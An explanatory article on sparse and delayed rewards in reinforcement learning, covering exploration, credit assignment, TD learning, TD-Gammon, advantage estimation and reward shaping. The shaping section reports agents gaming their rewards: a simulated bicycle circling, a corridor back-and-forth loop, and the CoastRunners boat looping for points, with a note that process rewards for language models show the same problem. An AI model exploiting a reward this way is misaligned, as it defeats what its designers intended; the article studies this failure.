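# Sparse rewards in reinforcement learning: delay, exploration and credit assignment

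## What a reward at the end of an episode leaves the learner to work out

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number, and the task's designer decides what earns it. A driving program might earn reward for every metre of track it covers. In many other tasks, the agent receives a reward only once, at the end. For example, a game of chess ends in a win or a loss, and a proof passes or fails the checker. A single reward given at the end for the result is called an outcome reward.

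Outcome rewards are attractive because they are simple to state. *Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm that has to open a box and put a block inside. A force sensor in the box can detect the block, and that is enough to define the task. The paper also argues that a bare reward leaves the agent free to find solutions its designer never thought of, whereas a more detailed one pushes it towards the designer's own. But a bare reward gives the agent very little to learn from. The agent must first stumble on a success, which is the problem of exploration. The success may come long after the choice that made it possible, which is the problem of delay. The agent also receives only one number for the whole episode, although some of its actions helped and others did nothing. Working out which actions helped is the problem of credit assignment,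 which Marvin Minsky described in 1961.

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, treated exploration and learning from delayed reinforcement as separate central issues. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) names exploration and credit assignment as the two challenges for language-model agents whose reward is zero until the last step.

### The basic quantities

An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. At each step t, the agent observes a state sₜ, which describes its situation, chooses an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights, θ. The reward that defines the task is called the extrinsic reward, to distinguish it from any reward a designer adds to help the agent learn.

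What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step until it arrives. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if 17 steps away, so the agent gains by hurrying. The discount factor also sets a horizon, the number of steps over which future rewards still count for much. As a rule of thumb, the horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

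The value function is the return the agent can expect on average. It comes in two forms, one for a state and one for an action taken in a state:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

A corridor adapted from Murphy's book shows how these quantities help an agent. Three rooms stand in a row, and the only reward is 1 for leaving by the far end. At γ = 0.9 the best policy gives the last room a value of 1, the middle room 0.9 and the first room 0.81. Turning back from the middle room gives no reward and leads to the first room, so that action is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and its advantage is 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171. An agent that knew these values could tell immediately that turning back was a mistake, even though the only reward is two steps away. However,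 the agent has to learn the values from that same delayed reward.

It can do so by waiting for the end of each episode and averaging the returns it sees. Or it can use bootstrapping, which updates one value estimate from a later one:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state and η, the learning rate, is a small number that controls the size of the step.

Many algorithms also adjust the policy directly. The basic policy-gradient update, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, is

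θ ← θ + η Σₜ γᵗ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. The bracket sets how far to move them, and whether to move along that direction or against it. The baseline b is usually an estimate of V(s), so the bracket is an estimate of the advantage. The update therefore makes an action more likely if the return that followed was better than expected, and less likely if it was worse.

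If the only reward is an outcome reward and γ = 1, then Gₜ is the same at every step. After a win, the update therefore reinforces brilliant moves and blunders alike.

### Sparse, delayed and outcome-only

Papers often use "sparse", "delayed" and "outcome-only" interchangeably for rewards like this, although each property can occur without the other two. Murphy defines a reward as sparse if it is zero for almost all states and actions. In Riedmiller and colleagues' version, the reward is 1 if the state lies within a small distance ε of the goal and 0 everywhere else. A reward is delayed if it arrives some steps after an action that helped to bring it about. It is outcome-only if the episode yields a single number for its result.

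| Reward | Sparse | Delayed | Outcome-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each time a gripper touches one small button, as often as it likes | yes | no | no |
| A wage for every step, paid fifty steps later | no | yes | no |
| A mark out of 100 for a task with a single action | no | no | yes |
| A win or a loss after 200 moves | yes | yes | yes |

The last row leaves out the difference between a reward that is sparse per step and one that is rarely earned. In a 200-move game, 199 moves earn nothing, so the reward is always sparse when counted by steps. But a player who wins half its games never has to search for a reward. The success rate, the share of episodes in which the current policy earns the outcome reward, is therefore a better measure of how hard exploration is.

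Counting non-zero rewards can also make a sparse reward look dense. In Taxi, a small test problem that *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) gives as an example of sparse reward, the agent loses 1 point after every action and gains 20 on completing the job. The reward is never zero, but the constant −1 gives the agent almost no information about which action to take, so it is no better off than if it had received nothing until the end.

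Papers use "sparse" inconsistently. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, calls human-feedback rewards sparse because they come only at the end of a text. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) calls rewards that come only at the end "delayed", and uses "sparse" for those that are neither immediate nor fully delayed. *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which tests value-learning algorithms, makes "sparse" versions of standard control tasks by adding up the ordinary rewards and giving the sum every third step. This delays the rewards slightly but doesn't make them hard to find, so doing well on these tasks doesn't show that an algorithm can find rare rewards.

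Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) criticize the same confusion between delay and sparsity in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that actions with delayed effects may still cause outcomes very often, whereas with sparsity the outcome stays the same whatever the agent does, except in rare cases.

### Three machines

Real tasks mix the obstacles, so it helps to isolate each one in a toy task. The toy tasks here are three slot machines, each with a left and a right lever.

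Machine A illustrates the exploration problem. In each episode, the agent pulls one of two levers ten times. Only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences earns a reward of 1 at the end, and the rest earn 0. An agent that chooses levers at random needs 1,024 episodes on average to succeed once, and it has a 37 per cent chance of no success in its first 1,024. With twenty pulls per episode, the average rises to 1,048,576 episodes.

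Until the agent first succeeds, its attempts do not make success more likely. Every return and the baseline are 0, so the policy-gradient update multiplies every direction by zero, and after a thousand failures the policy is unchanged. A sequence with nine correct pulls gets the same return as a sequence with none. The robot arm and its box present the same problem, which is why Riedmiller and colleagues call success by random exploration highly unlikely.

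Once an agent has succeeded and stored the sequence of pulls, it can repeat it. The delay between a pull and the reward is at most ten steps, and the agent doesn't need to work out which pulls mattered, because changing any one of the ten would have lost the reward.

Machine B isolates the problem of delay. The agent makes one choice, between two levers. Both lead to 500 idle steps, after which the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives none. An agent that chooses at random earns the reward in about half of its episodes, so finding it takes no special exploration. Because the agent makes only one choice, the credit doesn't have to be divided among several.

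The remaining difficulty is the delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 500 steps later is worth only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.0066 at the moment of choice. The left lever is still better, but small errors in the value estimates can hide the difference. If the right lever gave an immediate reward of 0.01, the agent would maximize its discounted return by choosing it and giving up the later reward of 1.

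A larger discount factor helps. At 0.999, the reward is worth 0.61. Murphy notes that γ can be set to 1 when the episode length is known, and this has no drawback in Machine B. But in a task with chance events along the way, a longer horizon adds more of their noise to the return.

Bootstrapping can be slow here. If the agent updates each state's estimate from the next state's during the episode, the first reward changes only the estimate for the last idle step, the second reaches the step before it, and so on. The agent needs about 500 rewarded episodes before its estimate for the left lever moves from zero.

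**Machine C** illustrates credit assignment. The agent again pulls ten times, and the episode ends in a win (1) or a loss (0). Only the first pull affects the result. The left lever gives a 60 per cent chance of winning and the right lever 40 per cent. Pignatelli and colleagues use a similar example without chance, in which the first action determines the result and every later action is formally optimal, even though it has no effect on the result.

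A random agent wins half the time, and the reward arrives after only ten steps. But the learner can infer very little from a single win, because a win can easily follow the wrong first pull, and the other nine pulls didn't affect the result.

Suppose the agent tries each first lever 100 times. If both levers led to a win 50 per cent of the time, the difference between their observed win rates would have a standard error of √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) = 0.071. The true difference of 0.20 is 2.8 times that, which is fairly convincing. But the agent does not know in advance that the first pull is the one that matters. It has to compare the levers at the nine other pulls on the same 200 episodes, and the chance that at least one of those pulls shows a gap of two standard errors by luck is about one in three.

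The policy-gradient update is subject to the same noise. If a policy with one weight per pull stays at fifty-fifty for 200 episodes, the updates to the first weight add up to about 10 in the right direction, measured in units of the learning rate. Chance adds noise with a standard deviation of about 5 to every weight, including the nine that do not matter. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5, the average return, reduces the noise to about 3.5 and leaves the signal at 10, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 2.0 to 2.8. This matches the ratio for the comparison of win rates because the update with a baseline in effect makes that comparison for all ten pulls at once.

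The problem in Machine C also arises, on a larger scale, in training language-model agents. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a choice between giving every step of an episode the same credit, which is crude, and comparing single steps with one another, which is finer but noisier.

### How much time each obstacle costs

Which obstacle slows learning most depends on the task. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, solved one case mathematically. Their agent chooses a series of velocities and must finish close to a target. They call the reward spatially sparse because few end points earn much, and temporally sparse because it depends mostly on where the whole series of moves ends. They stress that either kind of sparsity can occur without the other.

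When the agent starts far from the target, the learning time in their model grows roughly as

e^(d²/2) / d²

where d is the starting distance measured in target widths, and the random spread of the agent's own exploration counts towards the width. Going from d = 3 to d = 5 multiplies the time by about a thousand. The time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions. It does not grow with the number of time steps. Extra steps only add a later phase in which the agent, already able to reach the target, straightens its path, and that phase is quick. Vastola and Rajan also found a way round the worst of the slowdown. If the agent widens its exploration to match its remaining distance from the target, the time grows with the cube of the starting distance and no longer exponentially.

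This is good evidence that rarity can severely hinder learning, as it does in Machine A, but much weaker evidence that credit assignment is easy. The model describes learning with a small learning rate and a very large number of episodes, so the random variation in the updates averages out. That variation is the whole difficulty in Machine C, where the updates for the nine idle pulls average to exactly zero over enough episodes. Vastola and Rajan list further simplifications: the agent's actions do not affect the target, and each time step has its own weights, which they call unrealistic. They do not claim that the result holds in all environments.

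Exploration and credit assignment also interact. In Pignatelli and colleagues' account, exploration has to find the first success and supply more of them, and credit assignment then has to learn from them. They write that it is an open question how many successes credit assignment needs before the policy starts to improve, and a method that needs fewer makes harder tasks solvable.

### Rewards added to help

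An auxiliary reward is a reward that a designer adds to the extrinsic one to make learning easier. The main kinds address different obstacles, and the systems that used them show how much each kind could achieve.

A shaping reward is a reward for progress towards the goal. It is the most direct remedy for poor exploration, and it also shortens delays, because some reward now follows soon after a useful action. If Machine A gave a small reward for each correct pull as it happened, the agent would know the whole sequence after one episode and succeed in the second at the latest, whereas random play takes 1,024 episodes on average. But whoever designs the reward has to know what progress looks like, which in Machine A means already knowing the correct sequence. A badly chosen shaping reward can also change which behaviour brings the most reward, which is the bias that Riedmiller and colleagues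 object to.

An exploration bonus needs no such knowledge. It rewards the agent for reaching states that are new or that it predicts poorly. In the simplest form that Murphy describes, the bonus is large when the agent has rarely tried an action in a given state. The bonus addresses only exploration, and how much it helps depends on the task. In Machine A, it can at most stop the agent from repeating sequences that have already failed, which cuts the average wait from 1,024 episodes to about 512. The gain can be far greater in a maze, where wandering at random keeps leading the agent back to the same few rooms.

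Auxiliary tasks are extra prediction or control problems that the agent learns alongside the main one. They give it something to learn from while the extrinsic reward is still zero. Riedmiller and colleagues reward their robot arm separately for simple events such as touching something, moving an object or bringing two objects close together. The arm learns a policy for each event, and by switching among these policies it reaches situations from which it can obtain the main reward. Auxiliary tasks of this form therefore help with exploration too. They would be useless on the three machines, which have no objects to touch or move.

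A process reward scores an intermediate step, mainly to help with credit assignment. *TRACE* (2026), a method for language-model agents, traces the idea to work that labels individual steps of a model's reasoning or trains a second model to judge them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) distinguishes process rewards from credit assignment in the narrow sense, which takes the outcome as given and tries to divide it among the steps afterwards. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, similarly counts methods that redistribute the outcome's signal among actions as credit assignment proper, and treats reward shaping and exploration as related but separate.

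For Machine C, a perfect process reward would be a score of 0.6 after a left first pull and 0.4 after a right one. The learner could then learn from two episodes what would otherwise take 200. A person who understands the machine can supply these scores. A scoring model trained only on wins and losses would first need the results of those 200 episodes, so it saves effort only if its scores are also accurate for machines it was not trained on.

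## Learning from delayed rewards, 1961 to 1995

Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked how a program that has won a game of chess should divide the credit among the many decisions that led to the win. He thought that dividing it equally worked only when the decisions were largely independent of one another. He gave the example of Friedberg's machine, which tried to write short computer programs. It ran a random program of 64 instructions, and after each success it made every instruction in that program more likely to appear again in the same place. The machine learned to solve some very simple problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed the way it assigned credit, because rewarding instructions one at a time makes little sense when each is useful only together with others.

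Minsky's main remedies were to reward partial goals and to set problems in order of difficulty. He also sketched a device that learns which signals have usually come before a reward and issues its own reward when they appear. A value function serves much the same purpose. Minsky warned that a machine that learns from its own reward signals may drift away from the real ones.

Arthur Samuel had already built a checkers program that could learn at every move, without playing the game to the end. It scored a position by adding up weighted features of the board, then computed a second score for the same position by looking several moves ahead. It used the difference between the two scores to decide which way to adjust the weights. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reported in 1959 that the program needed only 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person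 who wrote it.

However, both scores came from the program itself, so if it had scored every position as zero, it would have found no differences and learned nothing. Samuel had to supply what he called "a sense of direction" in advance. To learn from winning, a program needs a chain of comparisons that ends in the actual result.

### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning adjusts each prediction towards the one that follows it. Richard Sutton worked on assigning credit for delayed rewards in his thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), and gave the method its first formal theory in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). In his example, a forecaster on Monday gives a 50 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, then raises it to 75 per cent on Tuesday. A TD learner raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon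 as Tuesday's forecast is in, whereas a conventional learner waits for Saturday's weather before making any adjustment.

For an agent that collects rewards, the difference between successive predictions is the TD error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This is the bracketed term in the bootstrapping update given earlier. The last step has no next state, so the error there is the difference between the reward and the last prediction.

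The simplest version, TD(0), uses each error to correct only the state the agent has just left. Sutton's more general TD(λ) also corrects earlier states, by an amount that shrinks with the time since the agent was there. To do this, the learner keeps a number e(s) for every state, its eligibility trace. At each step it multiplies all the traces by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, and then updates every state at once:

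V(s) ← V(s) + η δₜ e(s)

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the current state has a trace. At λ = 1, the traces shrink only through discounting, and the TD errors from any step onwards add up to the difference between the actual return and the estimate at that step. Sutton proved that, for predictions linear in the weights, TD(1) makes the same total change to the weights as a learner that waits for the outcome. TD(1) does this without storing the whole episode.

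The three-room corridor shows the effect of λ. Suppose all values start at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the agent walks straight through once and receives the reward of 1.

| | First room | Middle room | Last room |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one walk, λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After one walk, λ = 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| After one walk, λ = 1 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

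TD learning as described so far predicts how well the current policy will do. Chris Watkins extended the idea to choosing actions in his Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), which introduced Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The update uses the value of the action a′ that looks best in the next state, even if the agent takes a different one. The agent can therefore learn the values of the best policy while still trying other actions. Watkins sketched a proof that the estimates converge. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented Q-learning to control engineers as a simple way to control a system whose transition probabilities are unknown.

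### Five hundred idle steps

In Machine B, one-step updates need about 500 rewarded episodes to carry the reward back to the left lever. With a learning rate of 1, the lever's estimate is then correct, but a learner that uses the full return reaches the same estimate in one episode.

A learning rate of 1 is rarely usable, because it makes each estimate depend entirely on the latest episode. At a rate of 0.1, the lever's estimate takes about 5,000 rewarded episodes to reach half its final value. Sutton pointed out that a learner that stores an episode can work through it backwards, carrying the reward to the start in one pass. In Machine B, this solves the problem at a learning rate of 1, but at 0.1 it only reduces the 5,000 episodes to about 4,500, because each update still moves an estimate only a tenth of the way to its target.

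Eligibility traces help little over long delays. With λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, a trace decays after 500 steps to (0.95 × 0.99)⁵⁰⁰ of its initial value, or about 5 parts in 100 trillion. For half the trace to remain, γλ must be about 0.9986. Settings that work well over a few dozen steps are therefore almost the same as λ = 0 over 500.

### Bias and variance

The argument for bootstrapping is that the full return depends heavily on luck. Sutton imagined a player who knows from experience that a certain position loses 90 per cent of the time. In one game the player reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and happens to win. A learner that uses the outcome would rate the new position as good. A TD learner would more accurately rate it as bad, because it led to a position that usually loses.

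Sutton tested the idea on a random walk across five states in a row. Each walk starts in the middle state, and every step goes left or right with equal chance. Leaving on the right counts as 1 and leaving on the left as 0, so the correct predictions are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Sutton made 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learner went through each set repeatedly until its predictions settled, the error was smallest at λ = 0 and largest at λ = 1. When it went through each set only once, the best λ was about 0.3, because TD(0) was slow to pass the outcome back to earlier states. Learning from the full outcome (λ = 1) was still the worst.

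The walk favours TD learning in two ways. It lasts only nine steps on average, so there is little delay to overcome. Different walks also pass through the same states, so what the learner finds out about a state in one walk improves its predictions for the others. Machine B lacks this second advantage because its two levers lead to separate paths of 500 states each.

Shared states can also make TD learning fail. Sutton noted that this would happen if the bad position always led to a win when the player reached it from the new one. It also happens in Machine B if the idle steps look identical after either lever. One-step updates then give the idle states the average value of the two outcomes and pass that average back to both levers. The agent never learns to prefer the left lever, however many episodes it plays, although learning from the full return would distinguish them immediately.

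Statisticians call these two kinds of error variance and bias. Variance is random scatter in an estimate, which averages out with more data, while bias is systematic error, which may not. A bootstrapped estimate is biased as long as the later estimate it relies on is wrong. Sutton proved that TD(0) converges on average to the correct predictions in a class of problems that includes the random walk, so the bias fades with training in those problems. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, in which changing one state's value also changes others.

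Discounting makes a similar trade. Suppose every idle step in Machine B also gives a random reward of +0.1 or −0.1. Without discounting, this noise gives the return a standard deviation of about 2.2, while the true difference between the levers is 1. The agent would need about 80 pulls of each lever to tell them apart as reliably as 100 pulls do in Machine C. A discount factor of 0.99 cuts the noise to about a third but cuts the difference between the levers by a factor of 150, so the agent would need about 180,000 pulls of each. Discounting helps only if the effects of an action fade faster than the noise builds up.

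### TD-Gammon

The best-known early success of TD learning was TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program. It used a neural network to estimate each side's chances of a normal or a double win from any position. The program played both sides, always choosing the move that led to the position the network rated best. TD(λ) adjusted the network's weights after every move, although the only reward came at the end of the game.

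Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, reported that a backgammon network with no built-in knowledge of strategy surpassed comparable networks trained on a large set of human expert data. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reported that the best network given only the raw board position reached a strong intermediate level after playing 200,000 games against itself. It played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

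Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the stronger versions, and from version 2.0 the program also searched two plies deep. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games, and version 2.1 lost one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. These are small samples for a game played with dice, but experts who studied the program's moves also rated it at or near the level of the best humans. Some top players changed their standard opening moves because of its analysis.

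The program achieved these results even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which would seem too inaccurate for choosing between good moves. Tesauro found that similar positions had similar errors, which mostly cancelled when the program compared its options. A biased value function can therefore still support good decisions if the bias is about the same for every available action.

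Backgammon also avoided most of the exploration problem. Every game has a winner, so a network playing against itself wins half its games from the start, even when it moves at random. Games between random players lasted hundreds or thousands of steps, but human games take about 50 to 60, so the delay before the reward shrank as play improved. The dice forced the network into a wide range of positions. Tesauro warned that in a game without dice, a random player might repeat the same cycle of moves forever and never receive a reward.

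Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested how much of TD-Gammon's success was due to TD learning. They added random noise to a network's weights and played the altered network against the original. If the altered network won enough games, they moved the original's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the altered ones. After 100,000 rounds, this crude method had produced a network that won 40 per cent of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. They also found that a player's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15 and 85 per cent until the two sides had passed each other, so almost any move before then could still affect the result.

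Pollack and Blair concluded that TD learning had helped but was not essential, and that much of the success was due to the game itself. They thought their networks played about as well as Tesauro's from 1992, though Tesauro partly disagreed, and they did not claim to match the later TD-Gammon. Their result makes backgammon a poor guide to tasks in which an early mistake puts the reward out of reach or a beginner never wins, but it doesn't count against TD learning as a method.

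### Recency in place of cause

An eligibility trace measures how recently something happened, and the learner uses that to estimate how much it mattered. Suppose Machine B had a button that did nothing, and the agent pressed it one step before the reward. With the settings above, the button's trace would be 0.94 and the lever's almost zero, so the agent would give the button nearly all the credit. It could correct this mistake only over many episodes, including some in which it pressed the button after pulling the right lever and received no reward.

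Sutton wrote that exponential decay had an important advantage: a learner could compute it step by step. He added that other weightings were possible and might suit particular applications, and he did not present the decay as a theory of what caused an outcome. From 2018 on, researchers tried to assign credit using a learned estimate of which earlier actions had mattered, instead of elapsed time.

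### Generalized advantage estimation

Policy-gradient methods face the same choice between full returns and bootstrapping. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, applied the idea behind TD(λ) to the advantage, which sets how far the policy moves towards or away from an action. Their estimate is a weighted sum of the TD errors that follow the action:

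Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0 this is the one-step TD error. At λ = 1 it is the full discounted return minus the value estimate, as in REINFORCE with a baseline. Although γ and λ appear only as a product in the weights, a λ below 1 causes bias only when the value function is wrong, whereas a γ below 1 causes bias even with a perfect value function if the aim is to maximise the undiscounted total reward.

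Schulman and colleagues defined a response function to describe what discounting leaves out. For each number of steps l, it gives how much taking a particular action, instead of following the policy's average behaviour, changes the expected reward l steps later. In Machine B, the response is zero at every l except 500. Discounting effectively ignores responses at delays much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is harmless only if those responses are zero.

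As in the corridor, an agent that already knew the correct values would not have to wait for the reward. In Machine B with γ = 1, pulling the left lever moves the agent from a state worth 0.5 to one worth 1, so the TD error is immediately +0.5.

Intermediate values of γ and λ usually worked best in the experiments. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, the best values were 0.99 to 0.995 for γ and 0.96 to 0.99 for λ, and the robot learned a stable gait in the equivalent of 5.8 days of real time. One-step estimates were too biased to work well. The walking robots earned reward at every step for their forward speed, so these tasks rewarded far more than the final outcome. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, so even at γ = 0.995 the horizon was only about two seconds. Longer games needed a longer horizon, and the Dota 2 team raised the discount factor during training.

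### Errors that grow with the horizon

Sutton's random walk was too short to show how bootstrapping behaves over thousands of steps. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Their simplest task was a combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one action moved the agent forward and the other sent it back to the start. The agent lost 1 point at every step until it reached the end. The recorded data covered all the states evenly, so the agent did not have to explore.

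Park and colleagues compared one-step Q-learning with a version that adds up 64 steps of actual reward before relying on an estimate. On a lock with 4,096 states, the 64-step version passes values back in about 64 stages, while the one-step version needs 4,096. The one-step version's performance fell faster as the lock grew longer. Its TD errors were about as small as those of the 64-step version, but its values were much less accurate, and their errors grew with distance from the end. A network's estimates can therefore be nearly consistent from each step to the next and still be badly wrong at the start, much as Minsky had feared. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little.

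The same pattern appeared in four simulated robot tasks, such as moving eight cubes into place, with up to a billion recorded steps for each. None of the four standard methods solved every task, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. Using a network 35 times larger did not fix this in a separate test. Adding up several steps of reward improved results on many tasks. On others, the larger gain came from splitting the policy in two, with one part choosing a nearby subgoal and the other selecting actions to reach it. SHARSA, which does both, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, although it did not master them all.

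This evidence is stronger than a comparison of scores alone, because Park and colleagues measured the errors directly and ruled out many other explanations. But they also simplified the tasks to remove problems with vision and missing data. They note that longer returns assume the recorded behaviour was close to optimal within each short stretch. If it wasn't, the return includes the effects of mistakes a better policy would avoid.

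Shortening the horizon can also discard information the agent needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning from fixed-length segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data and no chance events. In Machine B, for example, if a learner cuts each episode into 64-step pieces and scores each piece only by the rewards inside it, no piece contains both the lever pull and the reward. Passing a value estimate from each piece to the one before it connects the pull to the reward, but only if the idle states still show which lever the agent pulled.

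## Rewards for progress and how they can mislead, 1994 to 2003

The methods described so far leave the reward unchanged and try to learn more from it. A designer can also add rewards for progress. The idea comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner taught animals new behaviour by rewarding successive approximations of it, a method called shaping. Lumen Learning's *Reinforcement*, part of a psychology textbook, explains that reinforcement works only if the learner already performs some version of the behaviour, and the same is true for an agent at Machine A.

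Robot builders adopted the term "shaping" in the early 1990s. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti used added rewards to pass a trainer's suggestions on to a small mobile robot. In *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994), Mataric used several levels of shaping on foraging robots, which performed better after a fixed training time.

In *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, Mataric (1996) described a foraging experiment in which four wheeled robots collected pucks and took them home. The robots already had behaviours for searching, going home, resting, spreading out and avoiding one another. They had to learn which behaviour suited each situation, as defined by four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot was carrying a puck. The robots couldn't try everything quickly or evenly, because the world was noisy and they shared it with other robots, so the problem was harder than one would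 expect with only 16 situations.

Mataric rewarded several goals separately and added what she called progress estimators, functions that give a small positive or negative reward for measurable progress towards one goal. She compared this scheme with rewarding the separate goals alone, and with ordinary Q-learning that rewarded a robot only for dropping a puck at home. She concluded that such rewards make learning possible in complex, changing surroundings. In her account, they encourage exploration and help with credit assignment by making a robot less likely to earn a reward by luck for the wrong behaviour.

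### The bicycle and the boat

The best-known failure of shaping involved a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to keep the bicycle upright and ride it to a target 1,000 metres away. They used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that uses eligibility traces and updates from the action the agent actually takes next. The agent had to learn both tasks at once, and a beginner that keeps falling over will never reach a target that far away, so they also rewarded the agent for riding towards the target.

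In Randløv and Alstrøm's first experiments, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They had rewarded it for riding towards the target without punishing it for riding away, so it earned reward on one half of each circle and lost none on the other. They reported solving the task in the end, but learning was still slow. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, wrote that the agent took 1,700 practice rides to learn and still could not ride in a straight line. Later agents trained in simulation have controlled real bicycles.

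Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the mistake with a corridor that has four positions and a goal at the right-hand end. The agent loses 1 point for each step between positions and earns 100 for stepping into the goal. To encourage the agent, the designer adds 3 points for every step to the right between positions. Walking straight from the far left to the goal now earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But a step right followed by a step left earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat it forever. Without discounting, this loop eventually earns more than any finite route to the goal. If the designer also takes away 3 points for every step to the left, the agent loses 2 points on each round trip and gains nothing by looping.

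OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 per cent higher than human players'. Designers have since run into the same problem with process rewards for language models.

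DeepMind (2020) later used the boat as an example of a shaping reward that changes the optimal policy, which is fair if the task is to finish the race. However, the points for targets were part of the game's own score, not something OpenAI had added, and the agent received no separate reward for finishing. Making it race would have required rewarding it for crossing the line as well as preventing the loop.

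### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding this bonus to the extrinsic reward does not change the optimal policies if the potential stays fixed during training and is zero at the end of every episode.

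The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The last one is zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀), and the agent can do nothing about the state it starts in. The same cancellation works from any later state, so for any policy

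Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The bonus lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. That amount is also the same for every policy, so a policy nearly optimal with the bonus is nearly optimal without it. In a task that never ends, γⁿ shrinks to zero, so the result still holds as long as the potentials are bounded.

Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential-based form is the only one a designer can rely on without knowing anything about how actions lead from state to state or about the extrinsic reward. If the bonuses along one route between two states add up to more than those along another, a task can be constructed in which the second route is slightly better by the extrinsic reward, but the bonuses make the agent prefer the first.

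A designer who does know these things has more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of one given task. Potential-based bonuses are only some of them. But to check whether a change meets the paper's general condition, a designer has to know which actions are optimal in each state, which is what the agent is being trained to learn.

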